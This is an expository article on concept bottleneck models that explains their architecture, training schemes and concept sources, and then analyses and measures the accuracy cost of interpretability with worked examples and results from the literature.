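# The accuracy cost of interpretability in concept-based models

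## Concept-based models and their linear readouts

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first scores an input, such as a photograph or an x-ray, on properties that people have words for, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur", which researchers call concepts. It then computes a prediction from those scores, usually by a weighted sum. An ordinary deep neural network instead maps pixels to a label through a great many unnamed internal numbers, which is why people call it a black box.

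A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a model whose prediction depends on the input only through its concept scores. Research groups applied this idea in 2009, building classifiers for faces and animals on top of human-specified attributes, but neural networks that learned to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its current name. In the paper's motivating case, a radiologist grades knee arthritis with a model's help and wants to know whether the grade would change if the x-ray showed a bone spur. With a CBM, she can overwrite the bone-spur score, and the model recomputes the grade from the edited scores. Koh and colleagues stress that this edit, called an intervention, shows how the model's output depends on the score but gives no evidence on whether bone spurs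 cause arthritis.

### One photograph through the model

Suppose the input x is a photograph of a northern cardinal, a red songbird with a pointed crest. The backbone, a large neural network, converts the pixels into a list of numbers called features. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the backbone is Inception-v3, an image-recognition network pretrained on a large general photo collection and then trained further on birds. A linear layer converts the features into one number per concept, called the concept's logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts each logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 1.4 becomes about 0.8. The backbone and linear layer together form the concept encoder, g, whose outputs are the concept scores c_1 to c_K.

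The second step is the linear readout, f. For each possible output r, here a bird species, it computes

logit_r = b_r + Σ_k W_rk · c_k

where c_k is the score of concept k, W_rk is the concept coefficient that links concept k to species r, and b_r is a constant, the bias. The softmax function exponentiates the species logits and divides each by their total, which yields probabilities that add up to one. A readout for 112 concepts and 200 species has 22,400 coefficients. Only this last step is open to inspection. The concept encoder remains a black box, as De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, concede for CBMs in general.

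This example uses invented numbers for three concepts and three species. The "score" column shows the encoder's output for the photograph, and the columns to its right show the coefficients.

| | Score | Northern cardinal | Summer tanager | Blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red breast | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Crest | 0.8 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
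| **Species logit** | | **2.1** | **0.2** | **−1.1** |
| **Probability** | | **84%** | **13%** | **3%** |

For the cardinal the sum is −2.0 + (2.0 × 0.9) + (2.0 × 0.8) + (1.0 × 0.7) = 2.1. Each product of score and coefficient is that concept's contribution to the logit, so a reader can see that the red breast added 1.8, the crest 1.6 and the beak 0.7. If a birdwatcher decides that the "crest" is only a ruffled feather and sets its score to 0, the cardinal's logit drops to 0.5 and the tanager's rises to 1.8, so the model predicts summer tanager with a probability of 78%. The other two scores don't change, because a standard CBM treats the concepts as conditionally independent given the image.

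The table uses soft scores, which are probabilities, rather than hard scores, which are either 0 or 1. Rounding the three scores gives 1, 1 and 1, which raises the cardinal's probability to 94%. A second photograph with a crest score of only 0.55 would produce the same result. Instead of rounding, the model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives the readout only vectors of zeros and ones and averages its predictions over them, weighting each by the vector's probability under the encoder. With either method, the readout never receives a degree of confidence. Soft scores preserve that confidence, but they can also carry information unrelated to the concept's name, a problem called leakage.

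In many models, the readout takes logits or other unbounded activations instead of probabilities, which changes how an absent concept affects the prediction. When the crest is absent, a probability near 0 contributes almost nothing to the cardinal's logit. A crest logit of −3, multiplied by the weight of 2, contributes −6, so the missing crest counts heavily against the cardinal. De Santis and colleagues label such contributions "NOT" followed by the concept's name. Interventions also need a convention for which value to set, because no single logit means "present". Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a concept that is present and to the 5th percentile for one that is absent.

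Concept-based models usually have a linear readout, but the definition doesn't require one. For knee x-rays, the same group mostly used a small three-layer network as the second step, and its coefficients can't be read off in this way.

### Three ways of training

Training a CBM in its original form requires the input x, the true concept values c and the true label y for each example. The concept loss L_C measures the error in each concept score, and the task loss L_Y measures the error in the predicted label. For classification, both are usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In the example, the task loss is −ln 0.84 = 0.17. If all three concepts are present, the concept losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, or 0.69 in total. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two loss functions.

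Independent training fits the two steps separately, each on true values:

g minimizes Σ_i Σ_k L_C(g_k(x_i), c_ik), and f minimizes Σ_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)

Here i runs over the training examples. The readout is trained on the true concept values but receives the encoder's imperfect scores at test time. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing. In the table, the same coefficients give the cardinal 94% on the true concept values and 84% on the encoder's scores.

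Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the readout on the encoder's own scores:

f minimizes Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i), with g fixed

The readout can now adapt to the encoder's errors. If the encoder often misses crests, for instance, the readout can shift weight to the beak. The encoder still learns from the concept labels alone.

Joint training fits both steps at once on a weighted total:

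f and g minimize Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_k L_C(g_k(x_i), c_ik) ]

The number λ sets how much concept errors count in the total loss. At λ = 1 the total for the example photograph is 0.17 + 0.69 = 0.86, mostly from the concepts. At λ = 0.01 the concepts add less than 0.01, and almost all of the loss comes from the species prediction. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for x-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes a black-box model with a narrow layer in the middle, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Because the task loss reaches the encoder, joint training can make the "crest" score a less accurate measure of crests whenever that improves the species prediction.

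### Where the concepts come from

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) divides CBMs into supervised models, which learn from human concept labels, and unsupervised models, which get their concepts either from large pretrained models or from patterns in a network's internal activity.

Concept labels originally came from human annotators. For the standard bird dataset, crowdworkers without expertise in birds marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on each photograph, and they disagreed over such things as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. The resulting labels describe the species rather than the individual bird, so all training photographs of a species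 share the same concept values, even when the wing is out of sight or the males and females look different.

Labels of this kind are expensive, and from 2022 on several groups replaced them with language models. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognizing each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They removed phrases longer than 30 characters, near-synonyms, and phrases too close to a class name, since a concept called "cardinal" would only restate the class "cardinal". They scored how well each image matched each concept with CLIP, a pair of networks that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, by taking the product of the image and text vectors. They then trained a linear layer on their own backbone to reproduce the pattern of these scores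 across the training images, and dropped every concept that the layer could not reproduce well.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, used the CLIP match directly as the concept score. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class, and a selection procedure picked phrases that were distinctive for a class and different from one another. Their readout passes its coefficients through a softmax, so every coefficient is positive and no concept can count against a class. A language model may propose concepts that no image can show. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts proposed for skin lesions.

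A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order: it finds patterns first, and names follow. It takes the backbone's feature vector a and rewrites it as a list h of feature activations, usually much longer than a, from which it then rebuilds the original:

h = ReLU(E(a − d) + e), â = D h + d

E and D are learned matrices, d and e are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between a and its reconstruction â, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of h. The penalty drives most entries to zero, so each image activates only a few. Each entry of h has its own column in D, which is a direction in the backbone's feature space, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active entries. The objective doesn't refer to human words, so researchers have to check after training whether a direction matches a nameable concept.

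*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on CLIP features and named each direction with the closest word among the 20,000 most frequent in English. It used the SAE activations directly as concept scores; in one example, "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the prediction "ball pit". De Santis and colleagues trust such names less and treat each as a hypothesis about what the direction responds to. They had GPT-4.1 propose a name from ten images that activate the direction and ten that don't, then label the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. They trained a new concept layer on those labels. The procedure produced 278 concepts for birds and 2,648 for a general image collection.

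Lists that long are hard for a person to survey. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large SAE pool and adds one concept per round, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining mismatch with a black-box model. The paper applies this method to text classification as well as to images.

### Concept layers on a frozen network

In the CBMs of Koh and colleagues, training on the concept labels changes the whole network, including the backbone. An alternative is to freeze a trained network and insert a concept layer and a new readout near its end. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this by defining each concept with a small set of example images. For the concept "stripes", they collected 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, ran them through the backbone, and fitted the flat boundary that best separates the two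 groups of feature vectors. The concept's vector v is perpendicular to that boundary. The concept score of a new image with features a is (a · v) / ‖v‖², which measures how far the image lies along v. The example images can come from a different dataset than the task images. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, count models with CLIP-based labels in the same family, because they also learn only a light projection on top of fixed features.

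These models follow the sequential scheme, and their readouts are usually sparse because a penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned this penalty to leave 25 to 35 nonzero coefficients per class. The readout generally learns from the true labels, not from the frozen network's predictions, so the result is a new classifier that shares the original's backbone but can disagree with the original on any given image. When the concepts were too few to match the original network's accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second term to the prediction, computed directly from the backbone's features. Such a term is a side channel, and a model with one no longer meets the definition of a bottleneck.

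### The datasets

Four image collections recur in the experiments. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and is usually used with the 112 processed attributes described above. Caltech warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet, which many backbones were trained on. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) supplies 36,369 knee x-ray observations, each with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten concepts, such as joint space narrowing, that radiologists use to assign the grade. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes close-up images of skin lesions, and its seven-class 2018 version has about 10,000 training images. A typical concept is the "blue-whitish veil", a warning sign of melanoma. ImageNet, with 1,000 everyday classes and about 1.3 million training images, is used to test methods at scale.

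### Three questions

This section covers three questions. The first is how much accuracy a model loses by predicting through concepts. This loss is measured by the accuracy gap, which is the accuracy of a black-box model trained for the same task minus that of the concept-based model on the same test data. The second is what a coefficient, such as the 2.0 between "crest" and "northern cardinal", shows about the crest's influence on the prediction. The third is what statistics of fit can show about a model's opacity, meaning a given person's lack of access to the facts needed to understand how it reaches its outputs. These statistics include accuracy, fidelity (how closely a simpler model's outputs match those of the model it imitates) and R-squared (the share of variance in a target that a fitted model accounts for). The answers depend on one another because, if part of a model's accuracy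 comes from something other than crests and beaks, the coefficient on "crest" and the quality of the fit partly measure that too.

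## The accuracy gap and when it is unavoidable

The accuracy gap is the black-box model's accuracy minus the concept-based model's, in percentage points. The definition doesn't specify which black-box model to compare with, and that choice can affect the gap more than the concepts do.

### The choice of black-box model

Suppose a CBM on a frozen backbone identifies 78% of bird photographs correctly (all accuracies here are invented). A linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts the species directly from the same frozen features, reaches 80%. Fine-tuning, which trains all the backbone's layers further on birds, raises the black-box model's accuracy to 85%. A newer backbone, also fine-tuned, reaches 91%. The CBM's accuracy gap is therefore 2, 7 or 13 points, depending on the comparison. Only the 2-point gap is due to the concept layer. The 7-point gap also includes the accuracy lost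 by freezing the backbone, and the 13-point gap also includes the advantage of a better backbone, which a CBM could use too.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare CBMs with a linear probe on the same backbone and point out that the accuracy gap between them can vanish for a reason unrelated to the concepts. In several recent CBMs, the encoder multiplies the feature vector a by a matrix G, and the readout multiplies the result by a matrix W. The species logits are W(Ga) = (WG)a, so the two steps together form a linear probe with weight matrix WG. If there are 512 features and the concept layer has 512 linearly independent outputs, a readout free to use all of them can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues prevent this by putting a nonlinear step, a ReLU, inside the encoder. A sparse readout also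 restricts the model, since 30 concepts per species are generally too few to reproduce an arbitrary probe. The same concepts can therefore show a clear gap with a sparse readout even if they show none with a dense one.

Unfair comparisons can make the accuracy gap look too large or too small. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a 1984 decision-tree algorithm, with a 2018 deep-learning model and blame interpretability for the difference. Rudin adds that tuning one algorithm can change its accuracy more than switching to another, and that researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more than the baselines. In a paper that proposes a new CBM, this incentive can leave the black-box baseline poorly tuned and make the gap look too small.

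### Four sources of the gap

A concept-based model can lose accuracy when its concept list omits something that distinguishes the classes, the encoder gets concepts wrong, a weighted sum can't express the rule that links concepts to labels, or a limit on the number of concepts forces the readout to drop useful ones. We can measure each loss separately by comparing a series of models, each with one more restriction than the last. The numbers are again invented.

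| Model | Accuracy | Loss | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 88% | | |
| Best rule of any form, from true concept values | 85% | 3 | Incomplete concepts |
| Best rule of any form, from predicted concepts | 81% | 4 | Errors in predicting concepts |
| Weighted sum of all predicted concepts | 80% | 1 | Limits of a weighted sum |
| Weighted sum of at most 30 concepts per class | 77% | 3 | Limit on the number of concepts |

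The losses add up to the 11-point gap. In practice, researchers can only approximate the "best rule of any form", for example by using a small neural network as the readout.

A loss in this table can also be negative. For instance, the processed bird labels describe the species rather than the photograph, so a rule that uses them can be more accurate than any model that uses only the photograph. Soft scores can have a similar effect at the next step, because leakage may give the readout more information than the true concept values would.

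The cost of incomplete concepts is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are 200 equally common bird species, and 10 pairs of species share every attribute on the list, while each of the other 180 species has a combination of its own. A model that knows every attribute perfectly identifies those 180 species without error. For the 20 paired species it can only guess between two, and it is right half the time. Its accuracy is at most

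180/200 + (20/200 × 1/2) = 95%

When all species are equally common, this limit is the number of distinct attribute combinations divided by the number of species, here 190/200. The missing attributes cause no accuracy gap if the black-box model confuses the same pairs because they look alike in photographs.

A weighted sum can fail even when the concepts are complete. Take a stairwell light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one of the switches is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. A model sees a photograph of the two switches and has to predict whether the light is on. Its concepts are "upper switch up" (c_1) and "lower switch up" (c_2), each true half the time and independent of the other. A linear readout predicts "on" when b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 is above zero, so a readout that is always right has to satisfy four conditions:

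- both down: b ≤ 0
- only the upper switch up: b + w_1 > 0
- only the lower switch up: b + w_2 > 0
- both up: b + w_1 + w_2 ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions for a single raised switch gives 2b + w_1 + w_2 > 0. Adding the other two gives 2b + w_1 + w_2 ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result. Every linear readout therefore gets at least one of the four equally likely cases wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75%. A readout with b = −0.5 and w_1 = w_2 = 1 reaches that limit and is wrong only when both switches are up. A small neural network would reach 100% on the same two concepts. So would a linear readout with a third concept, "both switches up", whose coefficient is −2.

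In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) also use exclusive-or as an example, and they observed the problem in MNIST-Addition, where a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The digits are the concepts, and they are sufficient for the task. The models also had a side channel. Those that could combine concepts only linearly were either very accurate but fully dependent on the side channel, or faithful to the concepts but very inaccurate. If the readout answers yes or no to each possible sum, the cause is the exclusive-or pattern: 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 make 5, but 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 don't. But a readout that gives each candidate sum s the score 2s(d_1 + d_2) − s², where d_1 and d_2 are the digits, and picks the highest score always adds correctly, even though each score is only a weighted sum of digit concepts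 plus a constant.

### The argument that a bottleneck must cost accuracy

Debot and Marra call a performance gap "inevitable" for CBMs in practice, because people can rarely list concepts that capture everything relevant to a task. A more general argument holds that any bottleneck must cost accuracy, since it can only discard information. It relies on mutual information, I(Y;X), which is the average number of bits by which knowing the input X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. The argument has four premises:

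1. The model computes the concept scores C from X alone.
2. Computation can't add information about the label, so I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X). This is the data-processing inequality.
3. A predictor with less information about the label is less accurate.
4. Training finds the best predictor from X for the black-box model and the best predictor from C for the concept-based model.

The claim that the model computes its scores from X alone is true of every CBM, though not of human annotations such as the majority-vote bird labels. The data-processing inequality then follows from the chain rule, which splits the information that X and C jointly hold about Y in two ways:

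I(Y;X) + I(Y;C|X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

The term I(Y;C|X) is zero, because the scores add nothing for someone who already has the input. What remains is

I(Y;X) − I(Y;C) = I(Y;X|C)

The right-hand side is the information that the input adds about the label once the concept scores are known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the concepts are complete, as in the light-switch example. In the bird example it is 0.1 bits if the photograph always identifies the species, because for one bird in ten the concepts leave two equally likely species, and distinguishing them takes one bit. A bottleneck can therefore discard much of the input, such as the background and lighting, without losing information about the label.

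Losing information doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose two equally common kinds of photograph receive identical concept scores. In one kind the bird is a cardinal 90% of the time, and in the other 70%. A model given the photograph can distinguish the two kinds, but a model given only the scores can't, so it has about 0.05 bits less information about the label. Both models still do best by always answering "cardinal", which is right 80% of the time. The condition I(Y;X|C) = 0 is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the concept scores to preserve the best achievable accuracy. The best predictor from C can't be more accurate than the best predictor from X, because a predictor given X can compute the scores and apply the same rule.

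Leakage also makes it uncertain how much information a real bottleneck would discard. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that CBM training does nothing to prevent leakage. The soft scores that represent the concepts may therefore supply some of the information that the true concept values leave out.

### Why a restriction can help with finite data

The remaining premise, that training finds the best predictor, fails for every model that learns from a limited number of examples. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) work out the consequences in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They don't define interpretability, and assume only that someone has marked some of the available classifiers as interpretable. Black-box training searches the full set H, and interpretable training searches the marked subset H_I. Both pick the classifier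 with the fewest errors on the training data.

The error rate of the chosen classifier has two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set. The estimation error is the extra error that arises because the training data led to a different choice. In these terms,

accuracy gap = (approximation error of H_I − approximation error of H) − (estimation error of H − estimation error of H_I)

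The first bracket can't be negative, because H contains every model in H_I. The second bracket can be large when data are scarce, because a smaller set of models has fewer ways to fit noise in the training sample. If the best model in H is wrong 5% of the time and estimation error adds 6 points, while the figures for H_I are 7% and 2 points, the interpretable model is wrong 9% of the time and the black-box model 11%, a gap of −2 points. With much more data, the estimation errors might fall to 1 point for H and 0.5 points for H_I, which would make the black-box model more accurate by 1.5 points.

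Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give the simplest formula for the effect of data. For a set of |F| models and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.07 for a set of 1,000 models and 0.34 for a set of 10^100. With 100,000 examples, the values are 0.007 and 0.034, so the smaller set's advantage shrinks from 27 percentage points to less than 3. These are upper limits on the error, and actual errors can be far lower. Rudin and Carlson note that large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, and that the way they are optimized seems to limit overfitting, for reasons theory doesn't yet explain well. A black-box model's size is therefore weak evidence that a restriction would help.

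Restricting the search to interpretable classifiers can even slow learning. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that when the larger set contains a nearly perfect classifier, the upper bound on generalization error (the difference between training and test error) can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A hundred times more data then reduces the bound by a factor of 100 rather than 10. If no interpretable classifier is nearly perfect, restricting the search gives up this faster rate.

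The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues applies to CBMs whose concept list is fixed in advance. It doesn't directly cover methods that select concepts using the training images, because H_I must not depend on the training sample. They leave that case as an open problem. Training a CBM with human concept labels also differs from a pure restriction, because the labels give the model information that the black-box model never receives.

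*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a further restriction improved accuracy on both concepts and classes. The restriction is a training penalty that limits how much information flows from the input into the concept scores. Tapli and colleagues try to narrow the gap by training the readout to match the logits of a linear probe as well as the true labels. This may help the readout find better coefficients, but it can't separate two species that have identical concept scores.

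Requiring interpretability can also make a model computationally harder to learn. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "(red and crested) or (small and striped) or (black and long-tailed)". Such a rule is easy to read, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always learn one in that form. An equivalent rule written as a long list of three-way "or" conditions can be learned efficiently, but it is hard to read. A researcher who insists on the readable form may therefore miss an accurate model that exists, and part of the measured accuracy gap will then come from the failed search.

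### The case against a necessary cost

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Rudin's argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, where simple classifiers often do as well as complex ones after preprocessing. For example, Rudin says that COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors, is no more accurate than three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses. In another of Rudin's examples, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but readable models revealed errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy significantly. Comparing models on one fixed dataset can therefore miss accuracy gains that interpretability makes possible over repeated rounds of work.

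Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than black-box models even on structured data. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks. The best black-box method, a random forest, beat the main interpretable method by an average of less than 5% in accuracy.

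To explain why accurate simple models might be common, Rudin appeals to the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes, and used it for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class F whose training loss is within a margin θ of the lowest:

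Rashomon set = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + θ }

If the best model has an error rate of 10% and θ is 1%, the set contains every model with an error rate of up to 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set. Rudin argues that a larger set is more likely to include an interpretable model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

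Semenova and colleagues prove that if a simple class contains even one model whose true error is near the complex class's best, fitting the simple class gives an error close to that best. To show how likely this is, they suppose that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are in the Rashomon set (the models with near-best error), a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are, it takes 5,156. They acknowledge that no one chooses simple models at random. Models that use 112 bird attributes aren't scattered evenly among all functions of an image, and they could all be far from the accurate ones.

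Their other result does not rely on random sampling but requires two conditions. The loss must change smoothly from one model to a similar one, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models. However, the result depends heavily on the second condition, which already assumes that simple models can imitate the accurate complex ones. For CBMs, that assumption is in dispute. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice.

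Dziugaite and colleagues see no contradiction between such results and the trade-offs that others report. They take the Rashomon argument to describe cases in which the restriction to interpretable models adds little approximation error compared with how much it reduces estimation error. Their mathematics supports Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but equally allows that it can. Rudin and Carlson make the stronger empirical claim that an accurate and interpretable model can "pretty much always" be found, where the researcher may choose a suitable form of interpretability and revise the features. The shared-attribute and light-switch limits apply when the concept list is fixed and, for the light-switch limit, when the readout is also linear. Rudin would probably respond to both by adding the missing concept.

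### From tables to images and text

Several premises of the argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy come from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning. Rudin and Carlson expect methods to perform alike on columns such as age and blood pressure, but not on pixels or sound recordings. Images share structure, such as edges and textures, that neural networks can build into useful features. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) likewise describes deep networks as far superior to traditional interpretable models on images. In a CBM, the assumption that input features are meaningful holds for the readout, which takes concept scores as input, but not for the encoder, which computes those scores from pixels. The assumption also doesn't guarantee that the set of concepts is complete.

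The Rashomon argument also assumes noise. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that unpredictable labels, such as whether someone will be re-arrested within two years, make the loss more variable and overfitting more severe. Analysts respond by choosing simpler model classes, in which a larger share of the models is nearly optimal. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time and chance then flips 20% of the labels, its error rate rises to 26%, and the variance of its loss on a single example rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, direct the argument particularly at noisy tabular problems, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explicitly limits its claim about very sparse models to most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. A clear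 photograph usually shows which of 200 species a bird belongs to, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect that a bird classifier can be restricted without losing accuracy. That is more plausible for a model predicting x-ray grades on which radiologists disagree, especially when a hospital has only a few hundred of them.

Image classification also has many good models, in a limited sense. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* computes large sets of nearly equivalent image classifiers, but it holds fixed the backbone and the prototypes, which are parts of training images that the model compares with a new image. The result shows that many readouts can work equally well on one learned representation, but not that a short list of named concepts could replace the representation. The same distinction applies to Rudin's own evidence from vision, a prototype network about as accurate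 as the black-box network it was derived from. That network explains a prediction by pointing to similar image parts, such as the head of another sparrow, without having to put the similarity into words.

Text falls between tables and images. Single words have meanings, so a table of word counts has readable columns, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. In short film reviews, "good" and "not bad" are favorable, while "bad" and "not good" are unfavorable. The label is the exclusive-or of the concepts "contains a negation" and "contains a positive adjective", so a weighted sum again gets at most three of the four cases right. A concept such as "recommends the film" would remove the problem for the readout, but the encoder, which remains a black box, would then have to account for how the words combine.

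## How large the measured accuracy gaps are

In theory, the accuracy gap can be positive, zero or negative, so its size has to be measured in experiments. Published gaps range from about −16 percentage points, where the concept-based model is more accurate, to more than 20. Much of this variation comes from experimental design, especially how many concepts a prediction may use and how strong the black-box model was.

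### Human-labeled concepts

Koh and colleagues made the first broad comparison with modern networks. Their black-box model had the same architecture as their CBMs, including a narrow layer with one unit per concept, but they trained it on the task labels alone. They also trained a version without the narrow layer, and a multitask model that learned the concepts as a side task but did not have to predict the label from them. For knee x-rays, they measured root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grade on a scale from 0 to 3.

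| Model | Bird species, share wrong | Knee grade, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Black box without the narrow layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Multitask model | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| CBM, joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| CBM, sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| CBM, independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On bird classification, concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are less accurate than the black box by 2.4 points with joint training and 6.8 points with sequential training. On knee x-rays, both the joint and sequential CBMs do better than the black box, with a mean squared error about 10% lower.

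The ten x-ray concepts come close to defining the label because they are the signs radiologists grade by, while the 112 bird attributes were not chosen to be sufficient for telling 200 species apart. Errors in the concept scores also reduce accuracy more on the bird task. The sequential CBM gets 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or about four per photograph, which can be enough to make it mistake one sparrow species for another.

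The concept labels also add more information in the x-ray task than in the bird task. Two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels, whereas the processed bird labels are determined by the species and add only which species share an attribute. The multitask model is trained on the same concept labels as the CBMs but has no bottleneck, so it helps separate the value of the labels from the effect of the bottleneck. On knees, it recovers 0.016 of the 0.023 difference between the black box and the best CBMs, and the remaining 0.007 is within the variation between training runs. Most of the CBM's advantage on x-rays therefore seems to come from the extra labels. On birds, the joint CBM trails the black box by 2.4 points and the multitask model by 3.7.

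Joint training removed most of the accuracy gap on the bird data without making the concepts less accurate. The joint model got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, slightly fewer than the sequential model. Its advantage shrank when Koh and colleagues gave the readout probabilities instead of logits as input, which raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder, though logits also allow more leakage.

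The x-ray results fit the argument that a restriction helps most when data are scarce. With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential CBM matched the black box trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues also derived a limit for a simplified case in which the concepts are noisy weighted sums of the inputs and the label is a noisy weighted sum of the concepts. They compared an independently trained linear CBM with a linear regression from the inputs straight to the label. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible model, and as the training set grows,

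excess error of the CBM / excess error of the black box ≤ [(k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the noise variances of the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a label variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the CBM has at most a tenth of the black box's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to about a half. The formula assumes that the concepts are complete, which is a better description of the knee grades than of the birds.

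The gap also depends on the test photographs. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. The black box misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint CBM 48.2%, a gap of −14.5 points. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and is less correlated with any one of them. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary concept list to give the same protection against changes in background.

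### Concept lists written by language models

The need for human concept labels limited these comparisons to a few datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free CBM takes its concepts from GPT-3 and its training scores from CLIP, so they could test it on five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 and 100 everyday classes) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). For each dataset, they also trained a sparse black-box model that predicts each class from 25 to 35 of the backbone's unnamed features, just as the CBM uses 25 to 35 concepts per class.

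| Dataset | Black box | Sparse black box | Label-free CBM | Gap to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% | 5.0 |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% | 2.4 |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% | 4.2 |

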